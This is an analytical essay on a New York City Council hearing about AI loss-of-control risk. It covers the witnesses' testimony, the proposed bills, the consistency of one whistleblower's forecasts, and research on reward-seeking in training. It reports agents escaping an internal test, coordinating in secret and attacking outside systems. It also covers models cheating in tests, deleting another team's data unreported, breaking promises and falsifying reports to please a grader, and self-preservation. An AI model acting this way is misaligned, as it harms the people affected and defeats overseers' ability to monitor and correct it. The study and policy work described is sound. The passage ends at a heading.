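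AI agents had recently broken into a series of outside systems, including those of several federal agencies, as Chen (2026) notes in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*. In New York, Hell Gate reports, the city comptroller was already seeing a spike in automated attacks on the software that handles the city's accounts, contracts and payments.

Menin is a regulatory lawyer who once ran the city's consumer protection department. She told Gioino (2026, *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*) that New York regulates everything from barber shops to nail salons, while AI has very little regulation. She had taught a course at Columbia University on what cities should do when the federal government is deregulating or failing to act, and she saw AI as one of the clearest cases of this. Gioino's history of federal efforts mostly supports her view. The first federal AI bill, in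 2017, did not pass, and nine closed-door Senate forums in 2023 produced a roadmap but no bill.

CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reports that the city said it was the first in the nation and the world to hold such a hearing. That can only be true in a narrow sense, because Congress has held hearings on AI for nearly a decade.

Menin invited the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, but none of them came. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at first declined to appear at all, but agreed after she threatened to subpoena them. On 28 September the New York City Council announced that those three companies and Meta would testify publicly under oath. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, did not appear despite a subpoena, and Stan reports that Menin plans to go to court over it.

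Coxon testified voluntarily and in person. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified remotely under subpoena. They may still have been willing to testify. Former employees often have confidentiality agreements, and a company may find it harder to object to testimony that the law required.

The three of them opened the hearing, according to EPIC, a privacy group whose lawyer also testified. The hearing lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*.

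### What a city can do about AI companies

The Council can compel witnesses, though it may need a court's help if a witness ignores it. It can also pass laws on what businesses sell and use in New York and set conditions for companies that want city contracts.

The council has used the second power on AI before. Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates the automated tools that employers use to make hiring decisions. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the country. A bill from May, described in the New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), would add an office of AI oversight to the consumer protection department. The office would take complaints from people who believe someone has used AI to break consumer protection law.

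Both measures deal with AI that someone is already using on New Yorkers. The city has no obvious power over how a company in San Francisco trains a model or uses it internally. But New York is a very large market, so a company that cannot sell an unsafe product there has a reason to make the product safer everywhere rather than build a separate version for one city.

State and federal governments can also block a city's AI rules. New York State can generally override its cities, and it recently enacted the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. President Trump set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws after the Senate voted 99–1 in 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on such laws. A city would be in a weaker position than a state. Gioino reports that the task force's first target, Colorado, gutted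 its own law five weeks after the department filed suit.

### Coxon's testimony

Coxon told the Council that the AI companies "run on a startup mindset", according to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, an Associated Press report (Izaguirre, 2026). He said they move fast, break things and fix them later, which works for a photo-sharing app but not for "the most powerful technology ever built".

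Coxon objects to companies relying on fixing problems later. When a photo app breaks, its users lose an afternoon and engineers repair it. If people lose control of AI, they can no longer make the repair, so a company that relies on fixing its mistakes afterwards has no plan for this. A defender of the companies could reply that engineers make most technologies safe by learning from failures, and that breakouts like the one at Hugging Face are useful because they happen while people can still respond. That is a good reply as long as the failures stay small, but Coxon expects them to grow because he expects models to become much more capable between failures.

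BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’*, drawing on CBS, reports that Coxon called the companies extremely reckless given the stakes. He also said that they "need to take safety much more seriously than they have". He spoke of "the companies" in the plural, which includes Anthropic, although he had told WIRED that it was far more responsible than OpenAI.

Coxon's most concrete claim, as reported by Stan, was that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. That matters more at an AI company than elsewhere, because the code includes the software that trains the next model, tests it and monitors it for bad behaviour. An accidental bug in the monitoring software could hide a problem for months. If a model ever planted a bug deliberately, staff would be less likely to find it in code they hadn't checked carefully.

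Besides having people read code carefully, companies can run automatic tests on it and have a second model review what the first one wrote. These checks work well against ordinary mistakes but are less convincing against a flaw that both models share or one that the tests weren't designed to find. Still, Coxon had been close to the daily work he described in this part of his testimony until a few weeks earlier, and a company could confirm or refute his account by publishing its review records.

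Izaguirre writes that Coxon told the Council AI could have tremendous upsides, but that things were more likely to spiral out of control without transparency and safeguards.

### "More likely than not"

Coxon told the council that humans losing control of AI was "more likely than not", which means a chance of more than 50%, with no upper limit. He said human extinction "could" follow but gave no probability for it, so it is wrong to say he called extinction more likely than not.

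The published versions also differ slightly. Stan and Izaguirre both have humanity losing control "to" these AIs, while BKReader has "of". Losing control "to" the AIs seems to describe a takeover, since they would gain the control that humanity lost, whereas "of" covers loss of control in the broader sense. "To" is better supported, because Izaguirre's and Stan's quotations agree word for word. But Coxon may not have chosen the preposition with much care, so it would be rash to conclude that he thinks a takeover is more likely than not.

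Izaguirre reports no date from the rest of Coxon's testimony either. Without one, the forecast could describe very different levels of danger. At a steady 2% a year, the total risk passes 50% after 35 years. To pass 50% by the end of 2029, the risk would have to be about 19% a year. Someone might want careful regulation over the next decade if they believed the yearly risk was 2%, but would want emergency measures if they believed it was 19%.

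Coxon again qualified his claim with "on the current path", though that path had shifted a little since September. Izaguirre notes that days after Coxon resigned, Amodei, Altman and Musk all said they agreed that AI development needs to slow down. At the end of September Trump, who has called fears about AI a "hoax", signed an agreement with the companies on voluntary steps. Coxon evidently thought none of this had changed the path much. The agreement largely lets the companies police themselves, and somebody still has to slow down first, even if everyone favours a slowdown in principle.

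### What Kokotajlo and Turner added

Coxon's claim depends on people failing to notice or fix a system whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Kokotajlo told the Council that the companies' ability to spot misaligned AI is poor and getting worse, and that their safety fixes may turn out to be "duct tape that will fall off later".

The duct tape image fits how training shapes a model's behaviour. If a model cheats on tests and the developer trains it until the cheating stops, the model may have learned not to cheat, or only not to cheat in ways the developer notices. It behaves the same in both cases until it is in a situation where nobody is checking. Kokotajlo was warning that training might produce the second result, and experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

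As an example of slow detection, Coxon said that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had reached the open internet during an internal OpenAI test, and "it took days for OpenAI to find out". Such a delay becomes more serious as models get faster. *AI 2027* has Agent-3 working at 30 times human speed, and at that rate each copy would do ninety days of human work in three unnoticed days.

Kokotajlo was also scornful of the argument that American companies must keep developing AI because China will. He said the country should not let its own companies risk people's lives even if China might later do the same. His argument is persuasive if the danger comes from the system itself, since an American AI that nobody can control is no safer for Americans than a Chinese one. It is weaker if American developers would be more careful, because holding them back might let a less careful developer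 take the lead. Coxon had called some of the fear of China excessive, but he also wanted countries to cooperate. A slowdown that includes China would avoid the dilemma.

Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". In its preview of the hearing, Hell Gate had quoted his warning that an AI following a "misaligned priority" might try to take control of key infrastructure and government functions. It also attributed to Kokotajlo an estimate of a 70% chance that AI leads to global catastrophe.

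The three men may disagree, but their figures don't show that they do, because each is for a different outcome. Turner's is for a takeover, Kokotajlo's is for a catastrophe of any kind, and Coxon's is for losing control on the current path. One person could hold all three views. He might see a one in three chance of a takeover, about a one in five chance that people lose control in some other way, and enough further risk from wars and engineered diseases to bring the total risk of catastrophe to 70%.

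Much of Turner's testimony was about whether companies listen to their own staff. He said he had tried to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. By his account, Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. He also criticised Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded oversight body. The Pentagon account is relevant to Coxon's complaint about pace because it describes a company that did not wait for its own safety review to finish, though it concerns what people do with AI and has little to do with AI escaping human control.

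### What the companies said

Four people represented the companies. Logan Graham heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities. Morgan Dwyer heads policy development and operations at OpenAI. Alice Friend leads AI policy work at Google, as does Shane Cahill at Meta. Only Graham's job is mainly technical, which limited what the panel could say about whether a model can be kept under control.

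The panel told council members that AI was already improving people's lives and that the companies were focused on safety. Graham said Anthropic welcomed "smart regulation" and that state and local governments had a role in developing it. He said mistakes with AI have "real consequences" for individuals, institutions and public trust, and added, "We have to work relentlessly to do the science of mitigating the risks." Coxon's view of the problem is close to this, but he and Graham differ over whether a company should keep building more capable models while that science is unfinished.

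Menin then asked each of them to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". None of them could, according to EPIC. Cahill had no precise framework to hand for quantifying it, and Menin called the inability to give a figure "troubling at best".

Dwyer answered "I don't know" and said it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Dwyer added that OpenAI should not train a model unless it can make an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer replied that what matters is the commitment to safety.

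Menin's reaction is understandable, but Dwyer had a point. If a company would refuse to run even a 1% risk, it should stop whether the risk is 1% or 20%. Dwyer's standard is much stricter than anything in the bills before the Council.

Dwyer's standard still requires someone to estimate the risk, because an "extremely strong case" that a model will stay under control is a case that the risk is very low. If OpenAI is training models and meeting that standard, it must believe that the risk from each one is well under 1%. If it cannot say so, it is unclear how it knows that it has met the standard. Menin would have done better to ask Dwyer for the case that the model OpenAI was training that week would stay under control.

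Menin's question was ambiguous. "The risk in the worst case" could mean the chance that the worst case happens or the amount of damage if it does, and she did not specify a date or a type of catastrophe. Even a witness eager to cooperate would have had to decide what she meant before answering.

People at these companies do have estimates, and Hubinger had published his a month earlier as his own opinion. Graham, however, was testifying under oath for a company, and a lawyer in a future lawsuit could quote any figure he gave. This supports Coxon's complaint that insiders are franker in private than in public, although caution under oath is a fairly ordinary reason for being less frank.

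Menin also asked whether the companies had liability insurance for catastrophic risk, and EPIC reports that none of the witnesses could confirm that they did. An insurer has to price a risk, so a policy would have put a number on it, which the witnesses would not do. This would work only for mid-sized disasters, such as an attack that shuts down a city's hospitals, because after human extinction there would be no one left to pay or to claim.

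Jumaane Williams, the city's elected Public Advocate, asked which guardrail the companies would resist hardest, on the theory that lawmakers should aim for that one. His office's press release, *NYC Public Advocate Questions A.I. Industry Leaders About Dangers and Safeguards* (2026), says that he also described a conversation with Anthropic's Claude about how far an AI might go to preserve itself through "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. An AI with the goal of curing cancer and an AI with the goal of winning at chess would both do worse if someone switched them off, so both have a reason to prevent it.

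The idea is important to Coxon's argument because it explains how a system could resist people even if nobody gave it a hostile goal. But Williams's chat with Claude is poor evidence for it. Claude has learned from many discussions of instrumental convergence, so it can explain the theory whether or not it would ever behave that way.

### The bills

The Council was considering ten bills. *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026), written testimony from the US Chamber of Commerce, lists the bill numbers and the main business objections.

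| Bill | What it would do | The Chamber's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 2602 | Make an outside body validate each AI system before a company can advertise, sell or use it in New York, and require a "kill switch" that a person operates | Works as an approval system and covers low-risk software |
| 2599 and 2603 | Set rules for chatbots and make companies disclose more to consumers | Could catch routine software and customer service tools |
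| 2600 and 2605 | Let New Yorkers sue over weak safeguards, and pay whistleblowers a share of fines | Encourages speculative lawsuits |
| 2601 and 504 | Require reports of AI safety incidents, and restrict deceptive deepfakes | Companies need time to verify the facts before they report |

The other three, numbers 161, 2604 and 2606, probably cover emergency planning, protection for workers who report dangers, and reports from city agencies on how AI affects their staff. The Chamber broadly supports the first two aims.

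Coxon's call for transparency and safeguards is broadly in line with the package, especially the disclosure bill. Carl Wilson, the council member who introduced that bill, said it would give consumers more information about how safe a model is. Coxon had also told WIRED that he might work for an outside auditor, so he presumably sees some value in third-party checks. That does not amount to endorsing bill 2602, and a law requiring such checks would also create more of the jobs he was considering.

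Bill 2602 has a large gap by Coxon's own account of the danger. It applies when a product goes on sale in New York, but he fears what happens when a company has a powerful model work on building the next one, which it can do without selling anything. The bill would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test when selling the system was not yet at issue.

The kill switch has a similar weakness. It helps only if someone knows when to use it, and OpenAI took days to learn that its agents had got out. It must also reach every copy of the system. But a legal duty to have a working switch would force companies to find out whether they can shut a product down, which is better learned in a drill than in an emergency.

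Third-party validation also needs a standard to validate against. The Chamber complains that several of the bills would make companies comply with standards that do not exist yet. Although this is a lobbyist's argument, it is sound here because there is no accepted test for whether a highly capable model will stay under control. Validators would also face the problem Coxon described to Axios, which is that models now recognise when someone is testing them. And if the developer chose and paid its own validator, Turner's criticism of Hassabis's industry-funded body would apply to that arrangement too.

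The Council could more easily address the Chamber's complaint about breadth, which is that the definitions of "AI model" and "AI provider" are so wide that they could cover everyday business software. Coxon is worried about a handful of the most capable models, so a bill limited to those would lose very little from his point of view and cost most businesses nothing.

The whistleblower bill comes closest to addressing the problem he described, because it is the one that could bring out information from inside a company. WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI* describes the rewards as a pilot for the first programme of its kind in the country. Coxon has said that many colleagues share his fears but stay quiet, and money might persuade some of them to speak. But the bill would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines a company owes for breaking a law. Coxon accused his employers of recklessness,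 not of breaking the law, so he would probably have earned nothing. The rewards would become useful once companies could be fined for breaking safety rules.

The right to sue would apply only after harm had occurred, when a company's weak safeguards had let someone "jailbreak" a model, which means tricking it into ignoring its restrictions. The threat of damages gives companies a reason to be careful now, but it deters them least from the disasters that Coxon is most concerned about, because a company would not expect to face a lawsuit after civilisation had ended.

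Many of the other speakers at the hearing focused on more immediate problems. EPIC asked the Council to deal with the harms AI is already causing New Yorkers. Williams listed suicides, sexual images of women and girls, and scams that copy a real person's likeness. The bills on chatbots and deepfakes address problems of this kind, and a city can do much more about them than about superintelligence.

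The latest clear evidence of the bills' status is from 26 October, when the Chamber published its testimony and still treated all ten as proposals. It urged the Council to consider whether they were necessary, given the RAISE Act. Each bill would need 26 Council votes to pass. The mayor could then sign it, veto it, or let it become law by not acting for 30 days, and the Council could override a veto with 34 votes.

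## Are his statements consistent with one another?

Coxon's statements can all be true together, mainly because they concern different events and dates. Someone can consistently think that today's AI is no threat to civilisation, that people could lose control of AI by the end of 2027, and that they probably will lose control at some point if nothing changes. But a couple of his remarks fit awkwardly with the rest, and the others are consistent partly because he left so much unspecified.

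Coxon made another forecast on NBC's *Meet the Press* on 13 September. According to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, he said he expected AI capabilities to be "quite scary" in six months to a year. That is between March and September 2027.

| Occasion (2026) | Event | Date | Stated likelihood | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X thread, 8 September | Extinction | End of the decade | "Could", as the belief of people building AI | |
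| Wall Street Journal, 8 September | Things "out of control", probably loss of control | End of 2027 | "Could" | Progress follows the most aggressive scenarios, which he says it is on track to do |
| TIME, September | Loss of control | Next couple of years | "The default trajectory" | Nobody acts to prevent it |
| CNN, 9 September | Threat to civilisation from today's AI | Present | No threat (paraphrase) | |
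| Fox News, 9 September | AI capable of a takeover | End of the decade | Could (Fox's summary) | No slowdown |
| TMZ, 11 September | Extinction | Within ten years | 10% (paraphrase) | Companies don't get things in check |
| NBC, 13 September | "Quite scary" capabilities | March to September 2027 | "I expect" | |
| City Council, 5 October | Loss of control | | "More likely than not" | Current path |
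| City Council, 5 October | Extinction | | "Could" | Current path |

### What consistency requires

An event is at least as likely to happen by a later date as by an earlier one, because anything that has happened by the end of 2027 has also happened by the end of 2029. A forecaster who gave a 60% chance of losing control by the end of 2027 and a 40% chance by the end of 2029 would contradict himself. Extinction through loss of control by a given date also cannot be more likely than loss of control by that date.

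These rules apply only to forecasts that assume the same conditions. Someone who expects a change of course can consistently think that the risk by 2027 if companies stay on the current path is higher than the overall risk by 2029.

Coxon gave so few numbers that he could hardly have broken either rule. The only two are the 10% chance of extinction within ten years, reported by TMZ, and "more likely than not", or over 50%, for loss of control, with no date given. In *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (2026), Gioino describes the Council testimony as "doubling down" on Coxon's September warning. Coxon did repeat the warning, but he had given no earlier percentage for loss of control, so there is no way to tell whether he had become more pessimistic.

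The two numbers are compatible. Suppose he puts the chance of losing control within ten years at 60%. If the chance of extinction in that period is 10%, then in at least five out of six cases where people lose control, some of them are still alive in 2036. This suggests, though he never said so outright, that he expects most losses of control to leave survivors, at least for a while. He might instead expect people to lose control late in the period, or after it. All of this depends on TMZ having paraphrased him accurately.

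### A worked example

The numbers below are invented, not Coxon's. They illustrate how the risk of losing control of AI can be very small today but rise enough to make a loss of control probable within a few years. Each yearly risk is the chance that people lose control during that year if they still have it when the year begins.

| Period | Risk during the period | Total risk by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
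| Rest of 2026 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 15% | 19% |
| 2029 | 25% | 40% |
| 2030 | 20% | 52% |

Multiplying the chances of keeping control in each period (0.999 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.80) gives about a 48% chance of keeping it throughout, and so about a 52% chance of losing it at some point. Adding up the yearly risks would give 65%, which is too high because people cannot lose control in 2030 if they already lost it in 2028.

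The yearly risk falls in 2030, which is consistent because only the cumulative risk can never fall. Getting through 2029 might suggest that the methods of control work better than people had feared.

Someone who believed these numbers could, without contradicting themselves, tell CNN that today's AI is no threat, the Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and the Council that losing control is more likely than not.

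### Where the fit is poor

A 5% chance is enough to justify "could", but it seems low for someone who says the world is on track for many of the most aggressive scenarios. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people have all but lost control by December 2027. Suppose there is a 60% chance that progress keeps up that pace, and that people can lose control in 2027 only if it does. A total risk of 5% then implies that, if progress is that fast, the chance of losing control by the end of the year is only about one in twelve. That is possible, since companies might take a year or two to give a very capable system enough access to do lasting harm, but it is an odd view for someone who thinks control will probably fail.

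Coxon's remark to TIME is harder to reconcile with his other statements. He called escape from human control "the default trajectory in the next couple of years", and a default is what happens unless somebody prevents it. A couple of years from September 2026 is late 2028, when the total risk in the example is still only 19%. He may have meant that the industry will spend those years heading towards a loss of control that comes later. But the more natural reading is that the loss of control will probably happen by then.

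A steeper rise in the yearly risk solves both problems. If the risk is 20% in 2027 and 40% in 2028, and the other yearly figures stay the same, the total risk is 20% by the end of 2027, 52% by the end of 2028 and 71% by the end of 2030. These numbers are also invented, but they fit all his statements in the table better than the gentler ones do. Numbers like these are probably the right starting point for reconstructing Coxon's view.

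His statements imply that the risk will rise very quickly, from 0.1% for the last months of 2026 to 20% for the following year. Coxon does expect an abrupt change. According to Gao (高) in *“AI风险吹哨人”作证*, a Chinese-language report on the Council hearing, he said that next year's models will be very capable and that AI is close to being able to do the research people have done until now. Gioino reports that he described his last work at Anthropic as an effort to "automate" himself, and that he thought AI was nearly able to do it. If that change does not come in 2027 or 2028, he has little reason to expect the risk to rise so steeply.

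The tension between his statements may also come from using one phrase for two events. Coxon told the Journal that "things" could be out of control, and he told the Council that "humanity" would probably lose control. Stix and colleagues describe a "strict" loss of control, which is permanent, and a "bounded" kind, which people might still contain. The day before Coxon appeared on NBC, Amodei published an essay describing something close to the bounded kind. Ma quotes Amodei's worry that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers that is hard to get rid of. Amodei thought it might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

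People could plausibly recover from that, though with great losses. If Coxon had such an event in mind when he spoke to the Journal, he could consistently put its chance by the end of 2027 at 25% and the chance of a permanent loss of control by then at 5%. "On track" would no longer seem too strong. But none of his quoted remarks make clear whether he meant such an event or a permanent loss of control.

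Coxon's statements about controlling AI and about kill switches are consistent because they describe two different abilities. By Gao's account, he told the Council that people cannot fully control any AI system they build and do not understand what drives its behaviour. On NBC, he said a kill switch would probably still work on a lot of AI systems, although there are a lot of switches. A company may be unable to make a model behave as intended in every situation and still be able to turn it off. As long as people can shut down the systems that matter, they have not lost control of them. Coxon warned that people might lose this ability if a swarm went on "an internet-wide hacking run", because copies could then be running on machines whose owners don't know they are there.

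### What "on the current path" changes

Coxon's forecast to the Council does not specify how likely companies are to stay on the current path. If the chance of losing control by the end of 2030 were 52% on that path, and there were an even chance of a change of course that cut it to 10%, the overall chance would be 31% (half of 52% plus half of 10%). Someone with those views could truthfully tell the Council that losing control is more likely than not on the current path, yet expect people to keep control overall.

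If governments impose a strict slowdown in 2027, Coxon's forecast will be neither right nor wrong, because its condition won't have been met. Coxon is also trying to bring about a slowdown. The more people his warning persuades, the less likely the industry is to stay on the path it describes, so if AI hasn't escaped human control by the end of 2030, that might mean that he was wrong or that people listened to him.

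Coxon has not said exactly what would count as leaving the current path. Public support for a slowdown is evidently not enough, since he was still using the phrase on 5 October, weeks after Altman had, as Ma reports, hinted at a pact between the leading companies. It is unclear whether a limited step would count, such as a company delaying one model by two months or Congress passing a weak law. If people were still in control in 2031, his defenders could credit any such step, and his critics could dismiss it as trivial. They could settle this only if Coxon had said beforehand how much of a slowdown he meant.

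Climate scientists have had a similar argument about "business as usual", a label for a future without new climate policy. Many studies applied it to RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions. A reader's comment on Gavin's RealClimate blog post *BAU wow wow* (2020) quotes a commentary in *Nature* that urged researchers to "stop presenting the worst-case scenario as the most likely one". The commentary warned that overstating the likelihood of extreme effects could make the problem seem unsolvable. A study can be right about what RCP8.5 would do to the climate and still mislead readers who assume that the world is heading for such high emissions.

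Coxon is open to a version of this criticism, because "on track" implies that a very fast scenario is now unfolding. He can answer that he chose the words deliberately and that progress really is that fast. That answer is good if the evidence supports his view of the pace.

### Which statements could be proved wrong?

Few of Coxon's statements could be proved wrong by events alone. If people are firmly in control of AI on 31 December 2027, he can still say that things could have gone otherwise. The same is true of Fox's version of Coxon's takeover forecast.

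The claim to the Council has a definite threshold but no deadline. A loss of control would confirm it, but no number of years without one would disprove it.

A deadline would help, although one outcome would not settle the matter. A reader might be undecided between two forecasts of the chance that people lose control of AI by the end of 2030 on the current path: a worried forecaster's 52%, from the worked example, and a sceptic's 2%. If the industry stays on that path and people keep control, an outcome the worried forecaster gave a 48% chance and the sceptic 98%, the reader's confidence in the worried forecaster should fall from 50% to about 33%.

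Coxon's 10% estimate for extinction is even harder to test. Nobody would be left to check it if extinction happened, and someone who gave a 10% chance of extinction would still expect people to be alive and well in 2036. If they are, a reader who started out evenly split between 10% and 0.1% should still give the higher figure a 47% chance of being the better estimate.

His forecast on NBC will be the first to reach its deadline, in September 2027 at the latest, and he said "I expect" rather than "could". But there is no measure of "quite scary", and many people already found AI scary in September 2026, so he could claim success almost whatever happens. Amodei's botnet scenario is more specific, and security researchers could use a sealed copy of a network to test whether a swarm of agents can spread and resist removal. But Amodei too wrote only that it "could" happen.

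The facts behind Coxon's forecasts are easier to check than the forecasts themselves. An anonymous survey of staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could show how many believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Researchers can test his "on track" claim by comparing the speed of AI progress with the dates in published scenarios. By the end of 2027, it should be fairly clear whether AI can do the job he was trying to automate. If companies still need about as many pretraining researchers as in 2026, and those researchers are not working much faster, he was wrong about what was nearly possible, and his early dates lose most of their support.

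It may be harder to observe whether people have kept control. Kokotajlo told the Council that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations" and still coordinated in secret. A useful forecast would name something that outsiders can check. For example, Coxon could say that if no leading company has delayed a major training run by more than three months, then by the end of 2028 at least one of them will have tried and failed for a week to shut down a group of its own AI agents. He might consider that too narrow, but outsiders could check at the start of 2029 whether it had come true.

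## Can AI companies stop a system from setting its own goals?

AI companies can greatly reduce the misbehaviour they know how to measure in their models. They cannot yet write a goal into a model directly, or inspect a finished model and confirm what its goals are. This supports Coxon's statement to the Council that people cannot fully control the AI systems they build and do not understand what drives the systems' behaviour. But "setting its own goals" can mean three things, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

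### Steps, aims and changes of aim

A model given a task can choose its own intermediate steps. Every AI agent does this, and agents would be useless if they didn't. It becomes a problem when the agent picks a step nobody wanted. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent was given the goal of freeing up space in a file store that several teams shared. The agent chose to do this by deleting a 9,100 MB item that another team was still using, and it finished without filing a report.

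Models sometimes take such steps even after identifying them as against the rules. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cybersecurity tests in which it counted a model as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. All the models tried to cheat without being prompted to, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, raised concerns about the prohibited actions but carried them out anyway. OpenAI has also published cases of its own agents misbehaving, some of which Constantin (2026) describes in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*.

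Training can also give a model an unintended aim. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right. It seemed to be seeking the coin until researchers moved the coin and the agent ran past it.

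Finally, a model might change its aims after its developer has released it. The billions of numbers inside a released model normally stay fixed until the developer trains it again, but its behaviour can still change a lot depending on what it reads, the notes it keeps and the messages it gets from other agents.

Coxon's remark about not understanding what drives a model's behaviour and Kokotajlo's warning about "duct tape" are both mainly about unintended aims left by training. The agents in the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's main example, were trying to do well on a test that people had set, so the attack is better evidence of agents choosing forbidden steps than of unintended aims. Press accounts of the hearing contain no evidence that released models rewrite their own aims.

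### Why training does not write goals in

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader usually scores each of the model's attempts, and the score depends on what the model did. The model's reasons affect the score only if they change the result.

Suppose one model tries to do what its developers intend and another tries to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, the two behave identically and get the same scores, so training doesn't favor either. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* makes a related point with a simple mathematical model. The reward doesn't determine how an AI model reasons internally, and the strategy it ends up with can depend on which ones it happened to try early on.

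Graders also make mistakes, and these can favour the wrong model. Suppose that a model begins 10% of its attempts by working out what the grader will check, and the rest by working out what the user wants. The grader passes 95% of the first kind of attempt but only 90% of the second, because it occasionally accepts bad work that looks right. If each approach grows in proportion to its pass rate, the first rises to only about 10.5% of attempts after one round of training, but reaches 49% after 40 rounds and 89% after 80. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a habit that goes along with success can take over without anyone rewarding it directly.

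*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this process with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in a trait's average level as the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. One experiment used a tiny model that chose from a fixed list of actions and was rewarded only for how good each action was. The researchers varied how strongly another trait correlated with quality. Although the reward stayed the same, how the trait spread depended on that correlation and on how common the trait was at the start. The equation tracked these changes very well.

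Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. A trick for one kind of puzzle might help in one environment out of a hundred, while working out what the grader rewards helps in all of them. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, had led to the same hypothesis.

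If the prediction is right, it is a problem for developers, who usually correct a narrow shortcut by varying the training. Moving the coin around the level would have taught the game-playing agent to look for the coin. But a model that correctly guesses what each grader wants will score well however much the tasks vary. Van der Weij and colleagues tested their framework on several training pipelines. The framework predicts which traits will spread, but it does not show how much any particular model already seeks reward.

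Developers write documents, some of them many pages long, describing how they want their models to behave, and they use these in training. This helps, but it cannot directly make the document the model's goal. The training software has to turn the document into examples or scores, and a model can learn to produce the behavior it describes without adopting its writers' goals.

### Does more training make a model follow its grader?

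Højmark and colleagues found that it did in one of OpenAI's training runs. They took four checkpoints (saved copies) from early to late in the training of o3, a reasoning model. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

The researchers trained copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers describing what the grader wanted. They couldn't just put this in the model's instructions, because a capable model may recognise that as a test and give the answer it thinks the testers are looking for. One copy read that OpenAI's grader rewarded one thing and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. A second copy of the same checkpoint read documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies behaved as the grader preferred, the model was probably tracking the grader. The documents never described how AI models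 behave, so the model had no example to imitate.

Most of the preferences were deliberately trivial, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader's preferences more than earlier ones did, whether the documents described a conflict between the grader and users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those others, the results changed comparatively little over training. That makes it less likely that the model had simply become better at absorbing documents.

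In the more worrying test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish its coding task only by using it. After reading documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished, the rate was 9%. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

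The 9% figure is a large improvement for a model that had been breaking most of its promises, since it was now honest in about nine cases out of ten, but the reason for the improvement is fragile. According to the documents in that condition, leadership also preferred finishing the task, and the model was honest because it predicted that the grader would reward honesty. If nobody is grading, or the model predicts that nobody is, it may have no reason to be honest.

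Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until it learned to tamper with the tests. On a set of short programming tasks, it shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. A second model, Kimi K2.5, went from 2 points to 15. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, mentions an August study by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

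The o3 trend may not apply widely, because it comes from a single training run, the tasks were mostly short, and companies give models safety training before releasing them. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt in December to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning for the tendency to develop, or the tendency may depend on how a company trains its models. Olmo may also not have learned what the documents said, since Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their method many times and warn that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret. In any case, reward-seeking does not look like an inevitable result of reinforcement learning.

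### Cheating that spreads between agents

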